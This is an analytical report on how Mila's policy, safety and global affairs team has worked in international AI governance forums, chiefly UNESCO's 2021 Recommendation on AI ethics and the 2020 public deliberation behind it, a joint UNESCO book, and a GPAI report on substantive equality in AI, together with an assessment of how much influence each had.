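# Mila's Policy, Safety and Global Affairs Team in International AI Governance

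## Mila's policy team and the forums it works in

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a research institute in Montréal that specialises in machine learning. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded it at the Université de Montréal. Since 2017 it has been a partnership between that university and McGill, with close links to the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. Most of its members are professors and their students. Its 2024-25 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*, lists 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers.

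A separate group at Mila, led by the lawyer Benjamin Prud'homme, works on public policy. In 2024 and 2025 it was called Policy, Safety and Global Affairs (the policy team). Part of its work takes place in multilateral forums, where several governments discuss or agree on common policy. Mila is not a government and has no vote in these forums, so any influence the team has must come through other means.

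Public money supports Mila, which is one of three national institutes under the federal Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, alongside the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Québec's government gave it $36 million in February 2026, and by September it was negotiating with Ottawa for more, "in the tens of millions", to advance open-source AI (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*). The federal AI strategy of June 2026 had already promised the three institutes and their researchers roughly 70 more research chairs and $130 million for turning research into companies (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). Mila also has ties to business. It claims 176 partner organisations, and the chief executive of the insurer Intact sits with university administrators on its *Board of Directors*.

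Mila advises the Canadian government and also receives funding from it, so the institute is not an outsider when a federal ministry asks it to prepare material for an international meeting.

### The policy team

International governance is only one of the team's jobs. According to his biography on Mila's website in October 2024, Benjamin Prud'homme was in charge of AI governance and policy, learning and literacy, responsible AI, and a portfolio of applied "AI for Good" projects. Much of the policy work is domestic. Mila and CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, have connected more than 20 public and civil society organisations with scientists who can answer their questions about AI. Mila's governance staff also helped write a guide to AI for Québec's colleges and universities.

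The team's name has changed over time. In 2023 Prud'homme was "Executive Director, AI for Humanity". By October 2024 he was Vice-President, Policy, Safety and Global Affairs, and he still held that title on Mila's *Leadership Team* page in July 2025. The programme for Mila's January 2026 policy conference left out "Safety", listing him as Vice President, Public Policy and Global Affairs. The Montréal Council on International Relations (CORIM) did the same later that year in its *Vice-Président, Politiques publiques et Affaires mondiales, Institut québécois d'intelligence artificielle (MILA)*. Mila's web page for the policy area was titled *AI Governance, Public Policy and Safety* in November 2025 and *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion* by December 2026. However, the French version of Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme* page still had "sécurité" in his title in November 2026.

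This may be because some of the safety work moved to Mila's AI Safety Studio, a group opened in 2025 that builds practical safeguards, for instance against chatbots harming users in psychological distress. That explanation is at least as likely as a political one, although the word "safety" had become contentious by 2025 and Prud'homme was giving talks about that.

The more consequential change is the departure of Anna Jahn, who had left Mila by January 2026. She came in 2022 from the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, and became Senior Director of Public Policy and Inclusion, the title given in Mila's *Anna Jahn*. She worked on Mila's recommendations for the UN Scientific Panel on AI and launched the Mila AI Policy Fellowship, which pairs outside experts with Mila researchers for six months. She now runs a research centre at McGill, according to the Centre on Media, Technology and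 Democracy's *Toute l'équipe*.

Prud'homme remains on the team. In January 2026 his colleagues were Sally Guy, head of government relations, Henri Vilandré, a policy adviser, and Isadora Hellegren, who leads the Fellowship. According to Mila (2026), Hellegren was also the lead organiser of the policy conference. The first Fellowship cohort had 13 members, whose projects ranged from AI in international courts to gaps in the EU's AI Act. Mila's best-publicised international work in autumn 2026 was outside the policy team. Its headlines were about agreements with the German research centre DFKI and the French institute Inria, and with the software maker Mozilla on open-source AI. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, was the public face of all three.

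### Prud'homme's background and views

Prud'homme came to AI policy from law and diplomacy. He joined the Quebec Bar in 2013 and later advised Canada's foreign minister on human rights and multilateral relations, according to the OECD's profile of him, *Benjamin Prud'Homme*. Outside Mila, he has sat on the boards of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and a Québec observatory on inequality, and has been vice-president of Legal Aid Montréal. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he co-authored the white paper for COVI, a contact-tracing app that used machine learning to estimate infection risk. The paper discusses privacy at length.

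He also holds expert appointments to the OECD's network of AI experts, a consultative network at the United Nations, and UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, according to RAi UK's *Benjamin Prud'homme*. In April 2025 he took part in Singapore's conference on AI safety research, for which SCAI published a profile of him, *Benjamin PRUD'HOMME* (2025).

His stated interests across these biographies have consistently been multilateral forums, human rights, and the inclusion of marginalised communities in the whole life cycle of AI systems, which means giving these communities a say in how people design and govern the systems as well as protecting them from the results. The term "AI safety" usually suggests a somewhat different agenda, centred on severe risks from the most capable models. Prud'homme, a former adviser on multilateral relations, works on both, and he addressed the tension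 between them in a September 2025 talk to lawyers and researchers at the Court of Appeal of Quebec. His abstract, in IVADO's *Shaping the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Regulation* (2025), begins with the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chairs, turns to the politicisation of the term "AI safety", and ends with the part that "middle-powers and multilateral organizations could play" while the world order shifts. Middle powers are countries like Canada or France, which have diplomatic influence but can't set the terms alone. They have a practical reason to favour multilateral bodies, as well as principled ones, because other countries listen to them there.

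### Bengio's change of role

Bengio was Mila's scientific director until 2025, so outsiders could understandably have taken his views for the institute's. In March of that year he stepped down and became its scientific adviser to spend more time on AI safety research and international governance, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila Interim Scientific Director* (2025). Laurent Charlin served as interim scientific director until September, when Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research lab in Montréal, took over.

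In June 2025 Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit that develops what he calls Scientist AI, systems that try to understand the world and answer questions truthfully but do not pursue goals by acting in it. LawZero hopes such systems could also monitor AI agents. Mila incubated the organisation and serves as its "operating partner". LawZero has since acquired a separate identity, and in January 2026 it named its own board, chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation (LawZero, 2026). A month later the federal government signed a letter of intent to back it. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero was by then raising money to grow to more than 200 staff.

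Mila continued to pay for part of Bengio's public work. In 2024-25, according to its impact report, it raised nearly $2 million in donations to support his "global leadership in AI safety, public policy, and risk mitigation". This is the only sum in the report's governance chapter, and the wording does not suggest that the donations also funded the policy team.

### What the forums can do

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has 194 member states. Each has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every two years. The Conference can adopt treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, or recommendations, which are not binding. In November 2021 it adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Under UNESCO's constitution, members must submit a recommendation to their national authorities within a year and report on what they have done about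 it, but they face no penalty if they do nothing.

The OECD has 38 mostly rich member countries, works by consensus, and has a large professional staff in Paris. It can issue binding decisions, but its 2019 AI Principles are a recommendation. Canada, France and other governments set up the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) separately in June 2020 to sponsor practical projects by groups of experts. In 2024 it combined with the OECD's AI work in a partnership that then covered 44 countries, including some outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil. GPAI's experts write reports and build tools that governments can choose whether to use. The G7, where several of the same governments meet, is looser still. It brings together seven large democracies and the EU under a presidency that rotates each year, and its joint statements have no legal force.

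The AI summits have no charter and no permanent membership. The host government decides whom to invite, and companies and researchers attend along with ministers. The meetings at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 produced declarations, but a country that dislikes the wording can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. A summit can also start work that continues after it ends, such as the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned.

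Each of the United Nations' 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions do not generally bind member states, but they do bind the organisation, so the Assembly can create a new body and give it staff and a budget. In August 2025 it used that power to set up the 40-member UN Scientific Panel. The panel is to publish a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant" but "non-prescriptive", wording that Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila, highlighted in her abstract for the same September 2025 workshop.

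None of the AI texts from these forums can compel a government to act. Even if Mila gets a sentence into a recommendation, the idea has an effect beyond the document only if a ministry later writes it into a law or a budget.

### Taking part without a vote

Mila contributes to international forums by collecting other people's opinions and by writing reports. It helped collect opinions when UNESCO was drafting its Recommendation. In March 2025 it wrote an unsolicited policy paper on how to design the UN Scientific Panel. It also writes on commission. During Canada's G7 presidency in 2025, the federal industry department asked Mila, Amii and Vector for a report on how small firms adopt AI. An unsolicited paper may be more independent than a commissioned report, but nobody has asked to read it, so someone has to show that anyone in the negotiations used it.

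An organisation can also contribute by lending people. Staff who join a secretariat, which organises an expert body's work, can affect the schedule and perhaps the drafts, but the experts decide what the text contains. Named experts such as Prud'homme have more room to argue for a position. Still, an appointment to a network is weak evidence of influence, because the organisation may never have called on the person appointed.

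Mila also hosted more than 30 delegations between January and November 2025, according to its impact report. That count includes Canadian visitors, and the guests included public servants, think tanks and foreign business executives as well as elected politicians. The report puts international visits at about two a month, which would make about 22 over the period. When the King and Queen of Sweden visited that November, a business delegation of more than 80 people came with them. Such visits help people get to know each other, but it would be very hard to trace a policy to any one of them.

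### Who did what

Mila's own accounts are the fullest source on this work, but they do not clearly separate the institute's work from that of its members. In the impact report, Mila writes that "we" advanced the debate on AI governance by chairing the International AI Safety Report and launching LawZero, although other passages of the same document make clear that Bengio did both. Mila's year-end review, *Canadian AI Going Global* (2025), likewise presents his chairmanship as an example of Mila's international scientific leadership.

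Mila deserves some of the credit because it raised money for Bengio's policy work and gave LawZero its start. But crediting the institute can also obscure the policy team's work. The year-end review does not mention Prud'homme, although he is a named contributor to the first International AI Safety Report. The impact report credits "Mila" with advising the UN on its panel and does not mention Jahn. Partners' roles can also be obscured. A 2024 report on gender equality in AI is presented as a release by Mila and CEIMIA, the separate Montréal centre that supports GPAI projects, and only the next sentence identifies it as a GPAI initiative.

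Bengio's several roles make it harder to tell which Mila representatives belong to the policy team. In the job advertisement *Conseiller, Politiques IA et Sciences pour le Pr. Y Bengio*, Mila sought a policy adviser for his office who would report to a director of policy, prepare his talking points, and spend about 30% of the time travelling, with him or alone. The adviser would support his work at both Mila and LawZero. An official who met this adviser at a UN consultation would be talking to someone from Mila who was quite possibly not on Prud'homme's team.

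## UNESCO: the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and a joint book

Mila has worked with UNESCO on two main projects. In the summer of 2020, it helped run a public deliberation on a draft of the UNESCO Recommendation, early enough to affect the text, though the policy team's role in the deliberation is unclear. In March 2023, Mila and UNESCO published a joint book on AI governance. The book is clearly the policy team's work, but it came out sixteen months after governments had adopted the Recommendation.

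### From expert draft to adopted text

UNESCO's General Conference decided in November 2019 that the organisation should prepare a recommendation on AI ethics. In March 2020 its Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to draft it. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) by 15 May.

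A consultation between June and August produced more than 50,000 comments. More than 800 people or organisations answered an online survey, over 500 people joined regional meetings, and others took part in the deliberation workshops. The experts then revised their text and completed UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 7 September.

From then on, governments controlled the wording. Forty-eight member states sent comments, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working them into the draft. Delegates from 102 states negotiated online in April and June. The April session covered very little of the text, so a working group spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments before the June session, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021).

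The negotiators weakened some passages and protected others. Russia wanted the text to say that states would apply it "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was redundant in a non-binding document, but they accepted it. Delegates also agreed to stop describing access to information, and being told about algorithmic processing, as rights. But they refused a request from Russia and Iran to tie the provisions on open data to domestic legislation. They also kept a sentence against giving AI systems legal personality, although Japan wanted to keep the discussion open.

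The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. It sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to disassembly. States should put its principles into practice through laws or other measures, and involve businesses in doing so. One of its main tools is the ethical impact assessment, a study of a system's likely effects on work, the environment and people's rights. The text has no single definition of AI because the drafters expected any definition to go out of date.

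### The 2020 deliberation

Mila partnered on the deliberation with Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at the Université de Montréal directed by Marc-Antoine Dilhac. The project was called Open Dialogue on AI Ethics (ODAI), and Québec's government gave Mila $65,000 for it. Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics* (2020) described a plan for some 60 workshops in 25 countries, followed by a report to UNESCO's experts at the end of August. Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020) reports that the workshops and discussion sessions ran from 15 July to 10 August.

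The deliberation involved 611 people from 54 countries. There were fewer workshops than planned, but they took place in more countries. The fullest account is *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne et al., 2021). All seven authors belonged to Algora Lab, and only Dilhac and Vincent Mai also belonged to Mila. The paper describes the deliberation as a task that UNESCO gave to the Algora team. Mila co-organised and helped fund it, but nothing in the paper points to a role for Prud'homme's group.

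The team ran two kinds of session. In the 37 workshops, which had 287 participants in all, small groups each spent two and three-quarter hours on one theme, such as access to data or the environment. Each group began with an illustrated story about AI in everyday life. Participants then judged whether the corresponding parts of UNESCO's May text were relevant to the story, dealt with its ethical problems and could be applied in practice. They could also propose new wording. The team trained local facilitators, who recruited participants, led the discussion in a language the group shared and wrote up the results.

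The other 324 people, more than half of the 611 participants, attended 11 shorter sessions that were halfway between a deliberation and a webinar. Noiseau and colleagues acknowledge this format's limits. They define deliberation as a process that gives people time to hear arguments, change their minds and perhaps reach a common position, which two hours with a large group did not really allow. These sessions were therefore closer to an ordinary consultation.

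The participants were also far from representative of the world's population. Women made up 49%, and 41% of those who answered a survey afterwards said they belonged to a marginalised group. However, 73% had a university degree and 65% of respondents were between 18 and 34. The sessions reached nobody aged 65 to 74, and nobody without an internet connection could join. The team replies that it was looking for arguments that people from different places could agree on, not a representative sample. That is a reasonable aim, but the same article reports that agreement was clearest in countries where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI, so some of the consensus may have come from who took part.

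The harshest criticism came from Indigenous participants from several countries, who met in a separate session. They called UNESCO's process tokenistic and felt that the agenda and perhaps the results were already fixed. They also objected that their session came near the end. The organisers largely accepted the criticism. The month of workshops dealt with a finished draft, and as far as the organisers knew, UNESCO had not consulted Indigenous peoples specifically before the experts started writing it.

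Noiseau and colleagues list five emphases that the deliberation passed on to UNESCO:

- systemic inequalities of power between countries;
- the importance of local context when states apply the Recommendation;
- an intersectional approach to algorithmic discrimination, which looks at how, for instance, race and gender combine;
- more recommendations on information and communication;
- the emotional and relational side of using AI.

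One workshop, for young Canadians, produced proposals on climate and land justice for Indigenous communities, and these appear in the report to UNESCO, according to Kids Code Jeunesse's *KCJ hosts UNESCO Youth Open Dialogue on AI Ethics*.

### Whether the deliberation changed the text

The request on information and communication was the most successful. The preamble to the May 2020 version did not mention media literacy. The September draft added a paragraph saying that AI increases the amount of information, so people need better media and information literacy and access to "critical sources". The paragraph is longer in the adopted text, UNESCO (2021), and refers to "independent, pluralistic, trusted sources of information" and to the risks of misinformation, disinformation and hate speech.

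The adopted text preserves only part of the concern about power between countries. The May preamble warned that economic competition could lead states to focus their AI strategies on national and commercial interests. The September draft kept this warning and added a call for global solidarity. The adopted preamble still mentions solidarity, now linked to fair access to AI, but it drops the reference to commercial interests. It instead makes the much less contentious point that national strategies should follow ethical principles.

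Neither change can be traced to the deliberation. Communication and information is one of UNESCO's fields of work, so the experts had their own reasons to expand that passage, and online survey respondents may also have asked for this. The experts also had very little time for the organisers' report, which was due at the end of August. They finished on 7 September and had tens of thousands of other comments to consider.

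Another edit from the same weeks shows why timing is weak evidence of the workshops' influence. In May the experts wrote that transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets". By September they had written that it may require sharing them where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable. States kept that line in 2021, although Singapore was concerned about privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. This near reversal is not among the five emphases that the organisers highlighted. The experts were evidently making large changes that summer for several reasons, and only their working notes, or a table matching comments to edits, could show which came from the workshops.

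Evidence shows that the experts' side received the material. In November 2020 a speaker presenting the draft at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, mentioned "some inputs" from the workshops with Mila, according to IGF's *OF21 Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). UNESCO's draft put the number of workshop participants at about 500, not 611. The organisers' side has sometimes claimed more. Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* presents the Recommendation as the result of the participants' report and the expert committee's work, which leaves out the governments that rewrote much of it. Noiseau and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the deliberation had actively contributed to the September draft, but that it remained to be seen whether citizens' views would survive into the final version.

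The one other visible trace of Montréal in the drafts was the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a set of principles from 2018 whose participatory method the deliberation reused. The preamble named it in both May and September. Delegates later moved the long lists of other initiatives to an annex of the meeting's report, so the Declaration does not appear in the preamble that states adopted.

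### "Missing Links in AI Governance"

The policy team's role is much clearer in the book. Mila and UNESCO put out a worldwide call for contributions in 2021 and published 18 chapters. The lead editors of the book, published in French as *Angles morts de la gouvernance de l'IA* (Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi, 2023), were Prud'homme, Catherine Régis and Golnoosh Farnadi, a Mila researcher who works on fairness in machine learning. Amanda Leal de Lima Alves coordinated the project.

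Québec's international relations ministry and its research fund helped fund the book. In Mila's launch announcement (2023), the province's representative at UNESCO said the book would promote Québec's expertise to UNESCO's member states. The book was partly diplomacy for the provincial government, which helps explain why a province would fund a volume on global governance, though it doesn't discredit the chapters.

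The call brought in authors from universities, politics and civil society. Each of the three lead editors also co-wrote a chapter. Kate Crawford's chapter on data comes from her book *The Atlas of AI*, according to the list in AIhub's *Missing links in AI governance* (2023). Pauline Noiseau, first author of the article on the 2020 deliberation, wrote the final chapter, a feminist argument for an ethics of care in AI.

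Several chapters take up problems that the Recommendation left open. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini, who are known for research on bias in AI systems, argue for credible third-party audits, carried out by people independent of the organisation that built the system. Their proposal addresses a weakness of ethical impact assessments, since a ministry or company has an obvious reason to be lenient when it assesses its own system. The practical difficulty is that outsiders can test a product, but to examine its data or code they usually need the developer's permission or a law that makes the developer cooperate.

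Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, warn that AI can centralise decision-making and power. This concern is close to the first of the deliberation's five emphases and to the reference to commercial interests that disappeared from the preamble. Marie-Therese Png's chapter is about the paradoxes of participation for the Global South and civil society. It relates to the Indigenous participants' complaint of 2020, because people can be invited to comment without being allowed to set the agenda.

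Prud'homme's chapter, written with Bengio and three others, is about how AI ecosystems could do more to support socially beneficial innovation. Mila has a stake in this question because it runs such projects itself, including ones against climate change and human trafficking. Régis and Nathalie Voarino write about ethical principles that conflict when governments use AI in a pandemic. For example, a contact-tracing app that collects more data may protect health better but weaken privacy.

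UNESCO did not endorse any of these arguments. Prud'homme and colleagues include the usual notice that opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of UNESCO or Mila. The book and the Recommendation also involved different parts of UNESCO. The head of the communication and information sector wrote the book's foreword, while the social and human sciences sector supported the negotiations on the Recommendation. A chapter in the book therefore did not automatically become part of UNESCO's advice to governments.

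The early coverage was mostly publicity. AIhub and IT World Canada's *The urgent need for better governance of artificial intelligence* described the book's contents in terms close to Mila's announcement, without assessing its arguments. IGF's *WS #404 Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022) lists a workshop that Prud'homme, Anna Jahn and Leal organised with UNESCO staff to present the book's themes before publication. The workshop and book are good evidence that the policy team and UNESCO could work together over two years, but not that any government used the book.

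### Putting the Recommendation into practice

The obvious criticism of the Recommendation is that it is broad and unenforceable. Many of its provisions leave the hard decisions to someone else. During the negotiations, for example, Singapore noted that the line on sharing code did not say with whom developers should share it.

UNESCO replies that it helps states apply the text. The September 2020 draft already committed UNESCO to developing a readiness assessment, a method for finding out how prepared a country is to govern AI, covering its laws, education, infrastructure and economy. Russia argued in 2021 that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that assessments should happen only on request. Other delegations answered that the text now referred to "interested Member States", and a senior UNESCO official described the tools as support for countries that wanted it. The compromise kept the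 assessments but made them optional for each government.

By late 2024 UNESCO was carrying out readiness assessments in over 60 countries, according to Digital Watch's *WS #45 Fostering EthicsByDesign w DataGovernance & Multistakeholder*. That is roughly a third of its members. It also had an ethical impact assessment tool for particular algorithms. These assessments answer the criticism that the Recommendation is vague better than the criticism that it is unenforceable. An assessment can show a ministry that it lacks a data protection authority, for example, but the ministry still has to find the money and the votes to create one.

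AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, part of the same effort, is a network of specialists who can help governments put the Recommendation into practice. Its members include Prud'homme and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden, whom UNESCO introduced as a member at a session covered in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI*. The network could bring Prud'homme closer to legislation than his other links with UNESCO, because a country that has just finished an assessment may want advice on what to do next.

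The Recommendation has become a common reference point. UNESCO's 2025 Global Forum on the Ethics of AI drew more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum*. In June 2026 Latin American and Caribbean governments held their third ministerial summit on AI ethics. Thirty civil society and academic organisations from ten countries in the region prepared a joint position around the summit, and Globethics (2026), which organised their consultation, cites the Recommendation as part of its framework. Even where no law follows from the Recommendation, civil society groups can use it to hold governments to a text they have already accepted.

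Mila has continued to work on public deliberation, with different partners. It co-leads Democratic Legitimacy for AI with CIFAR and a McGill research centre, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The initiative is meant to bring citizens into AI governance "in Canada and beyond". It draws partly on the Paris Citizens' Assembly, a permanent body whose members draft policy with elected legislators. The 2020 participants had no such role after their report went to UNESCO.

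## The Global Partnership on AI, the OECD and the G7

The policy team's main project for GPAI was a report on equality in AI, which Prud'homme co-led. It came out in November 2024, a few months after GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work, and the merger limited the report's official standing.

### How GPAI worked before the merger

France and Canada announced the Global Partnership on AI in 2019. It had 15 founding members when it started in June 2020, according to CNW's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent*. By March 2024 it had 29 members, including the EU, and about 150 experts from universities, companies, civil society and governments. The experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Bengio co-chaired the responsible AI group when the partnership started.

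The OECD hosted the secretariat. A centre in Montréal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, while one at Inria in Paris supported those on work and innovation. In December 2023 members chose Tokyo for a third centre, to support work on generative AI.

The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, is a non-profit organisation separate from Mila. The chair of its board in 2024 worked on AI policy at Amazon, and none of the eight directors listed in CEIMIA's *Activity Report* came from Mila. The Canadian and Québec governments announced the centre in September 2019 (ISED, *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*, 2019). The federal government promised up to $10 million over five years and Québec $5 million (BetaKit, *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal*). The centre also raises money abroad, including $3.3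 million from the United Kingdom for projects on data justice and data trusts.

### What the merger changed

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement that was due to end in December 2023. Members could not agree on a new one, so they extended the existing agreement by six months. In March 2024 they decided to combine GPAI with the OECD's AI work rather than keep the old structure and move the secretariat elsewhere.

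The plan they approved, GPAI (2024), gave governments more control over the partnership's publications. All member countries sit in a Plenary, which decides by consensus. Experts, the three centres, businesses and civil society can speak there but not vote. For most reports, the secretariat writes an outline with the relevant experts, governments comment on it, and the secretariat then drafts the full text. The Plenary must approve the report before it can carry the GPAI and OECD logos.

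Experts and centres can still run projects outside this process under an "associated" label. Governments get three weeks to comment on a proposal, and the partnership's budget does not pay for the work. The centres still depend on their own countries for money.

The annual membership contribution for countries that do not pay into the OECD's core budget was also to fall from €54,000 to €20,000. This could make it easier for poorer countries to join, although all existing members must consent to each new one.

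### The equality report

The project began under the old rules, in the Responsible AI working group. Prud'homme, Catherine Régis and staff from the OECD and UNESCO were among those who first proposed it. Prud'homme led it with Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a researcher at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The project produced a long report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, and a shorter guide for governments, *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, by Hellegren Létourneau, Ricaurte Quijano and Prud'homme.

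According to the guide's credits, Isadora Hellegren of the policy team prepared it with contributions from the two leads. The credits list Hellegren and Anna Jahn as contractors of GPAI's centres, and Prud'homme as an "invited specialist", a different category from GPAI's own experts. The guide was therefore largely the policy team's work, but it also depended on CEIMIA staff, who supported the project throughout, and on a much wider group.

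Substantive equality means that people have equal rights and opportunities in practice, while formal equality only requires the same rules for everyone. A hiring system that rejects any applicant with a two-year gap in employment applies the same rule to men and women, but it will reject more women if more of them have taken time off to raise children. *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, by the Indian non-profit IT for Change, describes three parts of the report's approach: correcting systemic disadvantage, giving people a say in decisions, and respecting the dignity of misrepresented or ignored groups. IT for Change helped develop the framework for analysing the consultations.

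More than 200 people from over 50 countries took part. Derechos Digitales, Research ICT Africa and Data-Pop Alliance organised consultations with particular regions and groups. The project also consulted people from disability organisations, and the guide thanks a representative of a First Nations health commission in Québec for helping to bring in marginalised communities. The UNESCO deliberation of 2020 involved about three times as many people, but they discussed a draft that experts had already written, whereas some participants in this project helped at the "formative stages". With an average of about four people per country, the project could collect problems and examples but not find out how common they were.

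The report's central finding is that AI tends to reproduce the inequalities of the society that builds it, and that better training data alone will not solve this. Discrimination can also enter when people choose which problem a system should solve, design the system or decide where to use it. The OECD.AI article *AI for everyone?*, which summarises the report, adds that access to AI does not give people a say in decisions about its development and governance. Poor digital infrastructure, a lack of training and economic inequality keep people out of those decisions. The article also describes equality as one of the areas of AI governance with the least investment.

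### From problem to recommendation

The guide makes 14 recommendations in four areas. Those on inclusive design include hiring more people from marginalised groups throughout the AI sector and funding technology that such groups help design. On participation, the guide recommends that governments give the public a legal right to be heard before decisions about AI, and protect the collective data rights of groups such as Indigenous peoples. On transparency, it recommends a right to information about AI systems and mandatory human rights impact assessments. The recommendations on access to justice would make it easier to challenge discrimination.

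The guide recommends, among other things, permitting the processing of "special categories" of data, a term from European privacy law for sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. An auditor cannot check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. But a database of people's ethnicity is dangerous if it leaks or a later government misuses it. The guide pairs the recommendation with safeguards for sensitive datasets and for Indigenous control over data, which reduce this conflict but don't remove it.

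The guide's last recommendation is that governments revise their rules of evidence to ease the burden of proof for claimants. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application and she suspects discrimination. She sees only the refusal, while the bank has the model, the data and the results for other applicants. If she must prove her whole case, she will probably lose even if she is right. EU discrimination law already has a rule that eases this burden. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to show that there was none.

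She would still need some facts to begin with. Another recommendation would give her a legal right to detailed information about the algorithm and data behind the decision. A third would let equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination, file complaints without an identifiable victim, because people often don't know that an algorithm has treated them worse than others.

The main argument against shifting the burden is that even a careful company may find it hard to prove that a complex model did not discriminate, and some might stop using models that would have been fairer than human staff. The guide does not discuss this trade-off. Its examples are also thin, because it illustrates all its legal measures, from procurement to evidence rules, with the same three projects, none of which is an evidence law. The projects are a Māori model for governing data, an index of countries'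 AI policies, and a group that monitors technology used on migrants.

The guide is more practical about consultation, setting out eight steps from identifying the groups that a policy may affect to monitoring the results. It recommends that governments pay participants for their time, budget for sign-language and Indigenous-language interpreters, and report back on how they used people's contributions. A ministry could do most of this without passing a law.

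### What official standing the report has

Mila and CEIMIA launched the report and guide in Montréal on 26 November 2024. Anita Anand, then president of Canada's Treasury Board, attended, according to ANP's *New policy report presents key recommendations for gender equality and diversity*. Mila (2024) called the report the most comprehensive policy report to date on its subject.

Because the project was planned before the merger, GPAI and OECD members did not approve the guide, and its cover states that it "should not be considered to reflect their positions". The launch notice omits this disclaimer. The Responsible AI working group, rather than the members, agreed to publish the guide. It is a GPAI publication in that GPAI's experts produced it, but no government has agreed to its recommendations simply by belonging to GPAI.

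This reduced the report's authority, but it probably also protected the content. The new Plenary works by consensus, and it seems very unlikely that all 44 member governments would accept mandatory impact assessments and a lighter burden of proof, so an approved version would very likely have been weaker.

### Use since 2024

Most evidence of the report's use comes from meetings. In May 2025, Moyo presented the report at an African training course on internet governance (Moyo, 2025, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*). On 30 May, a roundtable in Dar es Salaam discussed how African policymakers could apply it, according to the programme (AfIGF, 2025). The OECD added the report and guide to its online AI library the same month, with a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own.

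These meetings brought the report to a region where its organisers had consulted people, which is better than only publishing it. But some of the audience was already close to the project. The plan for another session, IGF's *Building truly inclusive AI governance practices* (2025), lists five speakers, three of whom, including Ricaurte Quijano, appear in the guide's acknowledgements. None of these records identifies a government that has adopted any of the recommendations.

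The launch came three weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. In January 2025 his administration ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and in July an order against "woke AI" called such ideas a dogma that developers should keep out of models sold to the government. The United States belongs to the OECD, GPAI and the G7, which all seek consensus, so its opposition makes it much harder for any of them to endorse a report with "gender equality and diversity" in its title.

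The G7 ministers' December 2025 statement on small firms (G7, 2025) suggests what wording the group could still agree on. It supports "equal opportunity" by encouraging "women and communities left behind by globalization" to take part in training, but does not use the words "gender" or "diversity". That wording may reflect the statement's business focus as much as American pressure, but it is far from the report's call to change who holds power over AI.

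Other governments can still use the guide, since many of its measures fall under national law. Its arguments about evidence and access to information also apply to anyone harmed by an automated decision, so a ministry could use them without calling them diversity policy.

### Experts and centres after the merger

The merger combined GPAI's experts with the OECD.AI network, of which Prud'homme is a member. By 2026 the joint community had more than 240 experts, according to *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. Governments nominate members or the secretariat invites them, and there are no term limits. The experts advise on reports and join working groups, whose co-chairs attend the Plenary as observers. An ordinary member can affect a text most directly by persuading the secretariat while it is drafting. The rules also let governments designate national AI institutes to take part,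 so an institute like Mila could participate through designation as well as through individual appointments.

The three centres still run practical projects. In 2025 they opened applications for a third group of teams in a mentoring programme on responsible AI. Their 2026 plan has nine projects, including workshops to help governments share data and a network of laboratories that study AI in the workplace. Their mission statement still mentions diversity and gender equality, but none of the seven projects they describe publicly is mainly about either. The closest is a new project on AI for different languages and cultures.

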